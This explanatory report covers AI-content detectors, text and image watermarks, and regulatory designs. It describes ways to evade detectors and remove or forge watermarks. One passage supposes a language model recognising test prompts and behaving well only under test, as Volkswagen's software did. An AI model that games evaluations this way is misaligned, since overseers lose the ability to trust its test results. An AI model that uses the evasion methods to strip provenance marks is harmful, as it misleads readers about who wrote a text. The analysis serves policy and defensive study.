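For the unaltered text, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold for each detector and genre that best separated their own samples, which a regulator could not do for content it has yet to see. With a fixed threshold of 0.5 instead, Originality.ai missed 37% of the text from one model, Claude Opus 4. Jabarian and Imas also capped the false positive rate and measured how much AI text each detector could still catch. With a cap of 0.5%, GPTZero caught nothing, because even its strictest usable threshold wrongly flagged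 0.7% of human passages. With a cap of 1%, it caught at least 97% of each model's text. A small change in the false positive rate the law allows could therefore determine whether a detector is useful at all.

A newer test by the research organisation Epoch AI used the detector versions available in June 2026 and three later language models. Its human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words, all published before 2022, by 99 established authors. Together, the models wrote 297 passages from simple instructions and another 297 imitating particular authors' styles.

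| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged (of 495) | Plain AI passages missed (of 297) | Style imitations missed (of 297) | Scientific imitations missed (of 99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 30 (10%) | 25 (25%) |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 | 32 (11%) | 24 (24%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 (4%) | 1 | 53 (18%) | 29 (29%) |

The third column is the best field evidence for retraining. Generators had changed since the 2025 test, but all three commercial detectors still caught nearly all AI-generated text that had not been disguised. The two tests used different passages and instructions, though, so we can't tell from them how much of this result is due to the detectors' updates.

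The style imitations are less encouraging, because they required no training or special tools. Pangram missed 10% of them and GPTZero missed 11%, though these rates would have been 6% and 9% if Epoch AI had counted verdicts of "mixed" authorship as catches rather than misses. For scientific text by one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Pangram missed 16 of 33 imitations.

Neither test used a generator trained against these detectors, which is what a developer facing fines would build. The results better indicate how the detectors would perform against casual evasion. Casual evasion may still account for a large share of violations, since many people who break a rule will put little effort into hiding it.

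The false positive rates are also uncertain. A detector that made no errors on 495 passages could still have a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or 60 wrongful flags per 10,000 human texts. The sample also contained only well-known authors. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, ran a separate test using only human texts. Some detectors made no mistakes and others got every text wrong, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. Originality.ai did well in that test but wrongly flagged 10% of the fiction in Epoch AI's sample.

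Vendors also publish their own figures, which are not independent. Writing for Pangram, Emi (2025) claims in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* that the company's detector has the lowest false positive rate in the industry. Both independent tests are consistent with that claim for the three commercial products they compared, but Pangram chose the samples behind its own figures.

Jabarian and Imas predict a continuing arms race and do not expect their results to last. They want routine public audits, similar to bank stress tests, so that regulators can reset thresholds before abuse becomes widespread. Epoch AI points out that vendors can update a detector without notice, and the University of Kentucky warns its teachers that a detector's accuracy changes when new generators come out, so the audits would have to be frequent.

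### Catching old content with new detectors

A regulator can also gain an advantage by keeping published content and scanning it again with later detectors. A developer can train its next generator against the latest detector, but it can't change what it has already published. If the regulator rescans old content, each item has to pass future detectors as well as the current one, and its author has to decide how much to spend on evasion without knowing what those detectors will look for.

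In the earlier example, suppose a later detector catches 80% of the violations that slip through today, and the regulator can find and fine the person responsible half the time. Someone who games today's classifier then faces an expected fine of €40, so successful gaming is worth €60 instead of €100. At that value, it is worth lowering a violating score by at most 0.15, so the regulator can raise its threshold from 0.25 to 0.35 without letting more violations through. Honest authors whose work scores between 0.25 and 0.35 no longer have to pay to lower their scores, and those with higher scores pay less. A later check therefore helps honest authors too, provided that the later detector doesn't flag their work by mistake.

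The evidence for this is indirect. Pathak and Dufour's retrained classifiers needed labelled examples from similar generators, and a developer may have withdrawn the old model by the time of a later scan. False alarms also accumulate with repeated scans, as they do when several detectors are run at once, and an innocent author may be accused years after throwing away the drafts.

Rapid turnover among generators weakens the argument surprisingly little. It hurts a detector that must judge today's content, because there is always a new model it has not been trained on. But a later scan examines output from a model that has stopped changing, so the regulator has time to study that model. Many small variants of openly available models would be harder to keep up with, since somebody has to collect samples of each.

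Short-lived harms are a much bigger problem. If a fake video loses half of its remaining audience every day, 99% of its views happen within a week. A detector that recognises it a month later can support a fine but can't undo an election result or recover money lost to fraud. Even the fine depends on finding someone to pay it, which is realistic for a company with assets in the country but unlikely for an anonymous account used once.

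Retrospective detection therefore suits cases where the content remains available and its author still has a stake in it. A university can withdraw a degree and a journal can retract an article long after publication, so a student or researcher who evades today's detector may still be caught by a later one. Retrospective detection is less useful against someone who posts a fake on the eve of a vote, because they need to evade detection only until the polls close.

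## The case for marks placed by the generator

When a generator produces an item, its developer knows for certain that a machine made it. Retraining and rescanning are ways to recover that fact later. People who favour marking want an origin rule to require developers to mark the output as machine-made, so that enforcers can test for the mark directly. The developer can choose a pattern that people would almost never produce by accident and keep it when the model changes, whereas the traits that forensic detectors rely on may disappear.

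### Signed metadata

To sign a file's metadata, a provider writes a short note stating that its system made the file. The provider then computes a fingerprint of the file, a number that changes if anything in the file changes, and signs the note and the fingerprint with a private key. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes such notes for image files from its Claude models. They follow C2PA, an open standard that camera makers also use. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, C2PA is the only technology that meets the EU Code's criteria for signed metadata, although the Code does not name it.

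This check involves no statistics. A valid signature shows that the key's holder signed this exact file, so false positives are practically impossible unless someone steals the key. But the note is separate from the picture, and a screenshot copies only the picture. Tom's Hardware's *Claude will begin digitally watermarking marking AI-generated text and images* pointed out in August 2026 that Anthropic had announced metadata for images but no watermark in the pixels, so a copy of the picture alone would carry no record of its origin.

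### A watermark made of word choices

In plain text, the mark has to be in the words themselves. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to put it there. To write each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and a formula turns these scores into probabilities from which the model picks. The scheme changes the raw scores first. A program uses a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a green part and a red part, then adds a constant, say 2, to the raw score of every green token. The split changes from token to token, so the scheme doesn't favour the same words throughout.

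Adding 2 to a token's raw score multiplies its odds by e^2, or about 7.4. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "grey" is green, its probability rises from 50% to 88%. A word that was 99.9% certain, as "Obama" might be after "Barack", stays above 99% even if it is red. The watermark therefore has most effect where several words are plausible.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It goes through the text, reconstructs the split at each token and counts the green ones. Suppose a text has 200 tokens and the green part always contains a quarter of the vocabulary. Someone writing without the key would hit about 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 6.12. If the detector finds 90, then

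z = (90 − 50)/6.12 = 6.5

A count of 90 green tokens is 6.5 standard deviations above the number expected by chance. Text written without the key would reach that count less than once in a billion times.

### An error rate the provider can set

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text if z is above 4, which in the example means at least 75 green tokens. By their approximation, about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would exceed that threshold. (The exact figure for this example is closer to 6.)

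A watermark's false positive rate can be calculated without a sample of human writing. A writer who doesn't know the key can neither aim for green tokens nor avoid them, so about a quarter of her tokens will be green, whatever she writes and whether or not English is her first language. The randomness comes from the key, which the provider controls. A learned detector's false positive rate depends on how people write, so it has to be measured. To confirm a rate below 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, testers would need to run the detector on about 100,000 human texts without an error, whereas Epoch AI's test of commercial detectors had 495 texts.

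Repetition can invalidate the calculation. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name fifty times collects fifty green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each pair only once. Even at a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, scanning ten million human texts would wrongly flag 300 of them. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave this concern as one reason for withholding a text watermark it had built.

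The provider can't fix the detection rate in the same way, because it depends on how much choice the model had in wording the text. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' own test, the detector found 98.4% of marked 200-token passages at the threshold of 4. It missed mostly predictable passages, such as those the model had memorised from its training data.

### SynthID

Raising the scores of green tokens slightly distorts the model's probabilities, which can reduce quality. Google's SynthID-Text, introduced in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), changes only how the model picks a token. In its non-distorting setting, each response is as likely as it would have been without the mark. Anthropic compares this to playing a board game with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves still look random, but someone who knows where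 the players started in pi can check the sequence afterwards.

The model draws several candidates for the next token from its usual probabilities, sometimes drawing the same token more than once. A formula gives each candidate a value of 0 or 1 based on the secret key, the preceding few tokens (usually four) and the candidate itself. In each pair of candidates, the one with the higher value advances, with ties settled at random. Later rounds use different keys. To test a text, the detector recalculates the values and averages them. The average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

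Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give a formula for the strength of a single round, which is easy to derive. Let C be the chance that the two draws are the same token. If they are, the winner has the value 1 half the time. If they differ, the winner has the value 1 unless both have 0, so three quarters of the time. The overall chance is C/2 + 3(1 − C)/4, or

1/2 + (1 − C)/4

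This is 0.725 with ten equally likely tokens, 0.625 with two, and exactly 0.5 with only one possible token, which leaves nothing to detect.

Google has used SynthID-Text in its Gemini products since 2024. A comparison across about 20 million live responses found no significant difference in user feedback between marked and unmarked text, although Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google ran the comparison itself and published only aggregate results. Anthropic uses a version of the method in Claude models released since 2 August 2026. Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit marking to one region. By November it listed some older models as marked too. Images need a different method, and *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes a system that adds a mark to a finished image, whichever model made it. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that its images carry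 a SynthID mark.

### Who still wants detection to fail

A provider that must mark its output is in breach if its detector fails, so it is no longer the main adversary. *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (Knott, Pedreschi et al., 2024) adds two commercial reasons to want reliable detection. Developers want to filter out their models' own output because training on it indiscriminately makes the models worse, and recognising that output also shows developers how widely people use their products.

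Some users don't want their text marked. After Anthropic's announcement, the business press reported that customers were cancelling subscriptions. According to Nemecek and colleagues, a program that claimed to remove the mark collected more than ten thousand endorsements on a code-sharing site within a week, though nobody had published evidence that it worked. Some users expected worse output, and others feared that the mark would identify them. Anthropic says the mark contains no identifying information, and the published method doesn't include any. But a company could trace customers by giving each one a separate key, and outside tests wouldn't reveal this. Whether or not these fears are justified, they give providers a commercial reason to keep the mark faint.

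Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a larger gap. As Srinivasan (2024) explains in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, the original developer can neither see nor control what such a model produces on someone else's machine. SynthID-Text adds its mark in the program that picks tokens, and the user of an open-weight model runs that program. Some companies will also stay outside the system. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) raises the possibility that small countries will attract AI companies by not requiring marks, much as the Bahamas attracted cryptocurrency firms. A marking rule therefore works best on output from large commercial services, and people who want to hide their use of AI have a reason to avoid those services.

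### Why a watermark can't resist every attacker

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without making the output significantly worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether a candidate output answers the prompt as well as the original did.
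- The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality often enough and that, added together, can reach a wide range of other good answers.

The conclusion is that such an attacker can almost always get an unmarked output at least as good as the original, without knowing the key or even which scheme the provider used.

The new output can differ in meaning from the old one. A student who wants to hide the origin of an essay needs only another essay that would get the same grade. Zhang and colleagues expect the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, because a model that can write a good answer can usually recognise one. The assumptions are least plausible where a prompt has very few good answers, but such prompts leave little or no room for a watermark.

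The usual reply is that a rule can work without stopping determined attackers. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that weaker watermarks, which resist only specified kinds of change, can keep AI text out of training data and make cheating or misinformation harder. Srinivasan considers it realistic to make evasion hard enough that most AI content from popular models can be identified, but concedes that watermarks will be of limited use where the stakes are high.

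How high the barrier is depends on the scheme and the length of the text. In a strict version of the green-list scheme, which bans red tokens completely and makes half the vocabulary green, an editor who knows the key and changes 200 tokens of a 1,000-token text can turn at most 400 tokens red. The remaining 600 still give a z of 6.3. SynthID-Text is more fragile because each value depends on several neighbouring tokens. If someone without the key randomly replaces a share d of the tokens, and each value depends on a token and the four before it, the share of the signal that survives is

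(1 − d)^5

Replacing 10% of the tokens leaves 59% of the signal. According to Delbianco and colleagues, the text length needed for detection grows with the inverse square of the surviving share, so the text would have to be nearly three times as long. Replacing 20% leaves 33%, so the text would have to be about nine times as long.

The survey *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) reports that people struggle to remove a watermark by hand from texts of more than 1,000 words, and that marks can often still be found after paraphrasing. Nemecek and colleagues read the literature less favourably, concluding that paraphrasing with a second model substantially weakens the mark and that translation removes it. Both accounts can be right if text length explains most of the difference. But a second model can rewrite a text very cheaply, so evasion takes substantial effort mainly for people who edit by hand.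 The barrier argument is strongest for the many users who copy and paste because they have no reason to hide it.

### Marks on human work

Someone can also place a mark where it doesn't belong. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) defines spoofing as producing text, without the secret key, that the detector accepts as marked. A forger could use spoofing to embarrass a provider, or to disown a text by blaming a machine. If the marks contained customer numbers, a forger could incriminate a particular customer. The calculated false positive rate doesn't account for spoofing, because it assumes the writer knew nothing about the pattern.

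*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) tested a forgery attack on a small chat model watermarked with the green-list scheme. The forger's harmful texts had a median p-value of 0.002, so an unmarked text would score as high as the median forgery about once in 500 times. A detector that flags p-values below 0.05 would wrongly attribute most of the forgeries to the chat model, but one with a threshold of 0.00003 would not flag the median text. A strict threshold therefore helps against this forger, though a better forger might beat it.

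*Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* reports that texts with forged watermarks contain artefacts because the forger knows the key only imperfectly, and that statistical tests can use these to tell forged texts from genuinely marked ones. Signed metadata is much harder to forge, since a forger would need the private key. Srinivasan thinks evasion is the more common problem and is unsure how much forgery matters. *On-Device Watermarking* argues that forgery is more serious, because if people can get authentic images labelled as AI-generated, the public will stop trusting the label even when it is right.

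Human work can pick up a mark without any forgery. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) describes a communications team using Claude to clean up or translate its own press release. Anthropic says light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words for the mark to register, but confirms that a translation is fully marked because Claude chooses every word. It also acknowledges that a watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. A positive result is therefore good evidence that a particular model was involved, but a poor basis for accusing someone of not doing the work.

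### Choosing an easy test

Goodhart's law applies again when a provider tests its own marks, as the EU's Code allows. The authority then relies on the reported detection rate, which the provider can raise by choosing easier test content. Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected nearly all marked text at 200 tokens. Nemecek and colleagues, who have no stake in SynthID-Text, ran its public version in the non-distorting setting on two open-weight models and got very different results.

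| Watermark and model | Test text | False positive rate | Marked passages detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, OPT-1.3B | News, 200 tokens | 0.003% | 98.4% |
| SynthID-Text, Gemma-2-9B | Answers to open questions, 200 tokens | 1% | 39% |
| SynthID-Text, Gemma-2-9B | Answers to open questions, 400 tokens | 1% | 59% |
| SynthID-Text, Llama-3.1-8B | Answers to open questions, 200 tokens | 1% | 39% |
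| SynthID-Text, Llama-3.1-8B | Answers to open questions, 400 tokens | 1% | 56% |

The schemes, models and texts all differ, so the table can't show which of these caused the gap. Nemecek and colleagues also scored texts by a simple average, and the trained detector that Google distributes might do better. But at 200 tokens, the length above which the Code requires a watermark, the public version missed most marked passages even with a fairly lenient threshold. On program code, AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.57, barely better than chance. The Commission's Guidelines exempt source code, so this result mainly suggests that detection may also be poor on other predictable text.

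A provider could report 39% or 59% for the same watermark just by changing the length of the passages. It could also choose mild alterations for its robustness test. By Delbianco and colleagues' formula, replacing 2% of the tokens leaves 90% of the signal, while replacing 20% leaves a third, and either could be described as ordinary editing. *SynthID-Image* sensibly calls for comprehensive, reproducible benchmarks covering many transformations, but someone still has to choose the transformations.

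A provider could also game its tests by switching the watermark off wherever text is predictable, which would protect quality, and then leaving such text out of the tests. Nemecek and colleagues found no provider that discloses whether it does this. They found that the watermark itself did little harm to quality. On prose, it affected quality no more than a different random seed would. On code, one model's success rate fell by about three percentage points and the other's did not measurably change. A provider could make its watermark easier to detect by accepting more distortion, but its customers would notice the loss of quality sooner than a weak detector.

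### What outsiders could establish in 2026

*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) ran OpenAI's SynthID check on images shared on X, including 200 from OpenAI's generator. The check flagged none of the non-AI images and 36 of the 200 AI images. That 18% is a misleading measure of the watermark's reliability, because the images came from a week when OpenAI was still introducing it. The check found the watermark in none of the 145 images posted between 21 and 24 April, but in 36 of the 55 posted over the next four days. The incomplete rollout could explain the other 19, as could damage to the watermark when people edited or uploaded the images.

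Outsiders had no such check for Claude's text watermark, so Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to establish without the key whether the mark was there. In the test, the model completes many short sentences with one of four words, and its preferences among them are checked for shifts that depend on the preceding tokens, as they would under a watermark. The test found no sign of a watermark in ten set-ups on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked, although it easily detected SynthID-Text on a local model. One possible reason is that SynthID-Text skips any sequence of tokens it has already marked once. If a company's version also skips sequences that appear in the user's prompt, the test would be checking text that has no mark. Desyatirikov showed that this can happen on the local model, but not that it happens in Claude.

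A redesigned test gave stronger evidence of a watermark. On Fable, the share of answers using the model's favourite word varied by 57 percentage points depending on the preceding digits, compared with 7 and 12 points on two Claude models that were then unmarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. By November, Anthropic listed both of the other Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, as marked. Sonnet 5 now varied by 47 points in nearly the same pattern as Fable and refused no requests, but Haiku 4.5 still showed almost no variation. An unmarked model from another company, however, varied by 59 points on the same test. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation for Fable's results, but only Anthropic's detector could confirm that its text is marked.

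Some of the missing evidence would be easy to provide. Nemecek and colleagues want companies to publish matched outputs with and without the watermark, detectors that give a score as well as a verdict, and the settings they use. A company could do all of this alone, but accredited auditors, a shared test protocol and a common way to query every provider's detector would need cooperation.

Delbianco and colleagues propose a certificate that states its error rates and the conditions under which they hold. The provider calibrates the detector on a set of marked texts and a set of unmarked ones. The detector might rule out "unmarked" if a new text scores higher than 99% of the unmarked set, and rule out "marked" if it scores lower than 95% of the marked set. If it rules out neither or both, it reports an inconclusive result. In their simulation, texts of around 200 tokens could be too short for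 a definite answer after ordinary editing, so a detector that kept to its stated error rates would often have to report that the result was inconclusive. Those rates hold only if new texts resemble the calibration texts, so a certificate based on long, unedited essays would mean little for short, edited posts. An auditor would therefore need to choose the calibration texts, or at least check them against what people publish.

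## The case for judging conduct instead of scores

Even when an auditor chooses the calibration texts fairly, the provider is still judged by a score. Some people would rather base the law on what developers and users do and the harm that follows. Two developers can have the same flag rate even though one made its generator less abusive and the other trained it to evade the classifier.

### When a score can reward real effort

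Kleinberg and Raghavan's *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) works out when a score can lead people to choose honest effort. Its model allows for responses that the evaluator wants, whereas work on strategic classification, such as the spam and threshold models described earlier, tends to treat every response to a classifier as unwanted. In the model, a person divides limited effort among several actions, such as studying and cheating. The evaluator sees only the results, such as a test score that both actions raise, and looks for a grading rule that makes studying the person's best plan.

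Suppose a developer can lower its generator's violation score in two ways. A day of real compliance work, such as cleaning the training data, lowers it by 2 points. A day of cosmetic work, which changes only what the classifier reacts to, lowers it by 3. To lower the score from 80 to 20, the developer needs 30 days of compliance work or 20 days of cosmetic work. At €1,000 a day, cosmetic work saves €10,000.

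The regulator can't get the developer to comply by multiplying the fine by ten, making it rise steeply or charging it only above a threshold. If the developer replaces each day of compliance work with two thirds of a day of cosmetic work, the score stays the same, so the fine does too, and the developer saves a third of a day. A larger fine may persuade the developer to put more work into the score, but all of that work will be cosmetic.

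Kleinberg and Raghavan prove in general that no sensible scoring rule can induce an action if the person could replace it with others that take less effort and leave every measure at least as good. If no such replacement exists, a weighted sum of the measures can induce the action. So a regulator whose only measure rewards cosmetic work more than compliance needs more information, because changing the formula can't solve the problem.

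A second measure can make honest work the better strategy. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, a teacher grades both a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each grade, while an hour of cheating on either one adds 3 points to that grade and nothing to the other. If every further hour adds the same amount and the two grades count equally, an hour of studying adds 4 points in total and an hour of cheating adds 3, so the student studies. If an hour of cheating added 5 points, no weighting of the two grades would make studying the better choice.

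A second classifier would help a regulator catch gaming only if the tricks that fool the first don't also fool the second. A second classifier of the same design may not be enough, as Pathak and Dufour's face generators showed.

Evidence about conduct is another kind of extra information. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that an evaluator who could see exactly what people did could reward the right actions. Occasional inspections may be enough. In the €10,000 example, if inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering cosmetic work, compliance becomes the better choice once the penalty for being caught exceeds €100,000. If they also wrongly accuse 2% of developers who complied, the penalty has to exceed €125,000.

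Evidence of a developer's conduct matters most under an origin rule, which developers comply with by adding a mark to AI-generated content. The mark doesn't lower a forensic detector's score, so a fine based on that score would be the same whether or not the developer complied.

In the model, the evaluator knows how effort affects each measure, but a regulator facing a new generator may not know whether cosmetic work is slightly or many times more effective than compliance. A follow-up, *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), studies pass-or-fail classifiers and people who don't fully understand the rule, which is closer to the situation of developers facing a regulator.

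### Volkswagen's test-recognising software

The closest precedent is Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected when a car was being tested. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of harmful nitrogen oxides. According to the agency's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure.

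The cars met the standard in laboratory tests, but Volkswagen was still breaking the law because the Clean Air Act separately bans defeat devices. The Environmental Protection Agency defines these as devices that bypass, defeat or disable a required part of the emissions controls. The definition is based on what the device does to the controls, so passing the test is no defence. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three criminal charges and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

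But the ban did not uncover the cheating. The cars had been on sale for years by 2014, when an analysis by West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) cast doubt on how clean they were on the road. That analysis led the American and Californian regulators to the software, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. In September 2015, a week after issuing its first violation notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would start screening for defeat devices.

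The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) describes an earlier warning, a similar case from the 1990s. Makers of heavy diesel engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines passed, but after some time on the road their onboard computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to make them more responsive. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese and Nash, reports that the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, then the agency's largest enforcement settlement. But a heavy penalty deters little if a company thinks nobody will look, and about a decade later Volkswagen began selling cars with its own software.

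If a language model could tell a test prompt from a customer's request, and its training rewarded compliance only in tests, it might behave the same way without anyone programming it to.

Volkswagen's critics could check its cars independently because anyone with the right equipment can measure a car's emissions on the road. A regulator of AI content may lack that advantage, since no instrument gives a comparable reading for the origin of an unmarked text. An outside check would also need the provider's own records.

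### A gap that grew without defeat devices

Carbon dioxide emissions from cars show how far test results can differ from emissions on the road, even without a device like Volkswagen's. The EU sets each car maker a target for the average emissions of its new cars, as measured in a laboratory. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), an ICCT report, compares those official figures with emissions on the road. Real emissions exceeded official ones by 4% in 2001 and by about 37% in 2016.

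From 2017, the EU phased in a more realistic test, which narrowed the gap considerably. Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry meters that record their fuel or electricity use and the distance they travel, according to the European Environment Agency. The table shows the gap calculated from those meters' data on about 8 million cars.

| Year of registration | Petrol and diesel cars, including ordinary hybrids | Plug-in hybrids |
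|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

A plug-in hybrid registered in 2023 therefore emitted about five times its official figure on average. Díaz and colleagues attribute this mainly to the official test, which assumes that owners drive on electricity far more than they do. Manufacturers can benefit from that assumption without breaking any rule. Plug-in hybrids made up 9% of new car registrations in Europe in 2025, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026).

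It is harder to say how much of the growth before 2017 was lawful. The campaign group Transport & Environment argued in *Mind the Gap!* that the old test was outdated and that lax procedures let manufacturers manipulate it. That suggests companies took advantage of a weak test rather than installing software that switches the controls off.

For ordinary cars, the recent trend is small and depends on the data. In fuel logs that drivers posted on a German website, the gap was growing but still only 11–12% in 2021–2023. In Dutch data, it shrank from 2018 to 2022 and has grown since, according to TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation.

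The effect on climate policy was still large. Díaz and colleagues estimate that official average emissions fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, but real emissions fell by only 15%. Excluding zero-emission vehicles, the official figure fell by 16% and the real one by 1%, so almost all the apparent progress in cars with engines existed only in the official figures. A ban on defeat devices would not have prevented this if manufacturers were using the test as written.

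The EU is considering a correction that requires no proof of cheating. If the gap between a manufacturer's real and official emissions grows, its target becomes stricter in proportion. For example, if the target is 100 grams per kilometre and the gap grows from 20% to 25%, lowering the target to 96 grams keeps real emissions at 120. EU law requires the European Commission to assess by 2026 whether this mechanism could feasibly be used from 2030. Díaz and colleagues say it could start as early as 2027.

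Something similar could work for watermarks. If a provider reports that its detector finds 98% of marked texts, but outside researchers measure 80% on comparable material, the authority could judge the provider by the lower figure, whatever the provider's motives. The provider would then gain nothing by choosing easy test content.

### Rules about use and impact

Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, argue that rules for generative AI should generally target how people use a system and the consequences of that use. They would rely only sparingly on technical proxies, such as the computing power used to train a model or its benchmark results. Their proxies don't include the scores of content classifiers, but much of their reasoning applies to those scores too. A technical threshold goes out of date, covers some harmless systems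 and misses some harmful ones. It also encourages companies to reach the same result in a way the rule doesn't cover.

Their example of such a detour comes from EU legislation on genetically modified crops, which targeted crops altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which also produced commercially desirable traits. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as those the legislation covered.

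A rule about how content is used leaves less room for gaming. If the law forbids publishing a job advertisement that excludes people because of their race, an advertiser is responsible for the advertisement whether a person or a generator wrote it. The advertiser remains responsible even if the generator has learned to get such advertisements past a filter.

Wang and colleagues would still accept a technical rule if a rule about use is demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe and clearly due to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. One candidate they give is requiring image generators to have filters that stop them making intimate pictures of real people. Such pictures are cheap to make and do immediate harm on a large scale, so a remedy afterwards comes too late. They concede that people have evaded the filters built so far. The EU's ban on systems that make such pictures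 partly accounts for this, since a good filter score is not enough to comply.

Duties to mark AI output fit this approach poorly, because they apply however the output is used. Replacing them with bans on particular deceptions, such as fraud and impersonation, might satisfy someone who cares only about harm, but a reader who wants to know whether a person wrote an article would have no right to find out.

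### Training records and outside audits

Optimising against a classifier usually leaves evidence in the developer's files, because people write the reward function, filter the training data and choose which version of the model to release. The law could require developers to record every classifier that influenced any of these steps. The record would need to be complete because a developer can optimise against a classifier without meaning to.

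An entry in this record would not prove gaming. Under a content rule, training against an abuse filter can be a sensible way to make a model less abusive, and Cundy and Gleave found that training with a lie detector sometimes produced honest models. The record is useful mainly for identifying classifiers the authority can no longer rely on. If the developer trained against two of them, auditors can test the model with a third that detects different flaws. Under an origin rule, the entry is more suspicious because few developers would need to train a generator against an AI detector except to evade detection, though one innocent reason would be to make its prose less formulaic.

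The EU's Code of Practice requires much less. Bontcheva and colleagues ask signatories for a high-level description of how they have implemented its measures, but don't require them to list the classifiers used in training. Authorities that request this description must keep trade secrets confidential. The same protection could apply to training records, which would weaken the argument that companies can't hand them over.

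An independent auditor would have to check the records against the model. Transport & Environment complained that car makers paid the organisations that did the official testing, which gave those organisations a reason to be lenient. An authority could avoid this by choosing the auditor itself and billing the provider.

How much an audit can establish depends on the rule. Wang and colleagues note that a system built for one task, such as screening job applicants, gives auditors an obvious target and a limited range of inputs to test. A generator can be used for almost anything, and its behaviour changes with prompts and later fine-tuning, so a test before release may reveal little about the harm it will cause in use. This is a serious problem for content rules but a smaller one for marking duties, where the auditor checks specifically whether the provider's detector finds the provider's mark.

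### Making developers pay for harm

If developers have to pay for harm, a harmful item costs them the same whether or not a classifier flagged it. In the earlier worked example, users paid an extra 0.2 for forbidden content, and at a drift penalty of 0.1, violations that the classifier missed made up about 65% of the output. Now suppose each violation also costs the developer 0.3 in damages on average. A missed violation then earns 0.9, while a compliant item still earns 1, and missed violations fall to about 8% of the output. Harder optimisation previously increased the share of missed violations, but now it reduces it, to about 3% at a drift penalty of 0.05.

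This works only if the expected damages exceed the extra 0.2 that users pay. If one violation in ten leads to a successful claim, the damages in that case must exceed 2, which is twice what a compliant item earns. Some harms will never produce enough claims. A misleading article may slightly harm a million readers, none of whom has a reason to sue, and a missing watermark may not harm anyone in particular.

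A lawsuit against the company that built the model may also be hard to win. Courts usually hold people liable only for harm they could foresee, as Wang and colleagues explain, and are reluctant to blame the maker of a product with many lawful uses. A telephone company isn't liable for crimes people plan over the phone. Often another company has fine-tuned the model and a third has built it into an app. Product liability law can hold every seller in a chain responsible and let them argue over who pays, but it treats the supplier of a component differently from the maker of the finished product. Fine-tuning changes the model, so a court can't easily separate the component from the product, and Wang and colleagues expect costly litigation.

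They don't think this excuses the original developers, who keep control over the systems they release. There are also only a few of these developers, so a regulator knows where to start.

### Bans on circumvention tools

The Code contains a limited counterpart to the American ban on defeat devices. Under Measure 1.2, signatories may not market or promote tools "whose purpose is to circumvent the machine-readable markings" on AI content. They must also try to preserve existing metadata marks when their systems transform a file, and their terms of use must forbid customers from intentionally removing or tampering with such marks. Providers of open-source systems need only alert users to this as good practice.

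The clause applies only to companies that sign, and a company whose business is removing watermarks has no reason to sign. It also depends on the tool's purpose. It clearly covers a program sold as a watermark remover, but a translation or paraphrasing tool may weaken a watermark just as much and has plenty of honest uses. Because the clause protects only marks, it doesn't cover tools that hide unmarked AI text from forensic detectors.

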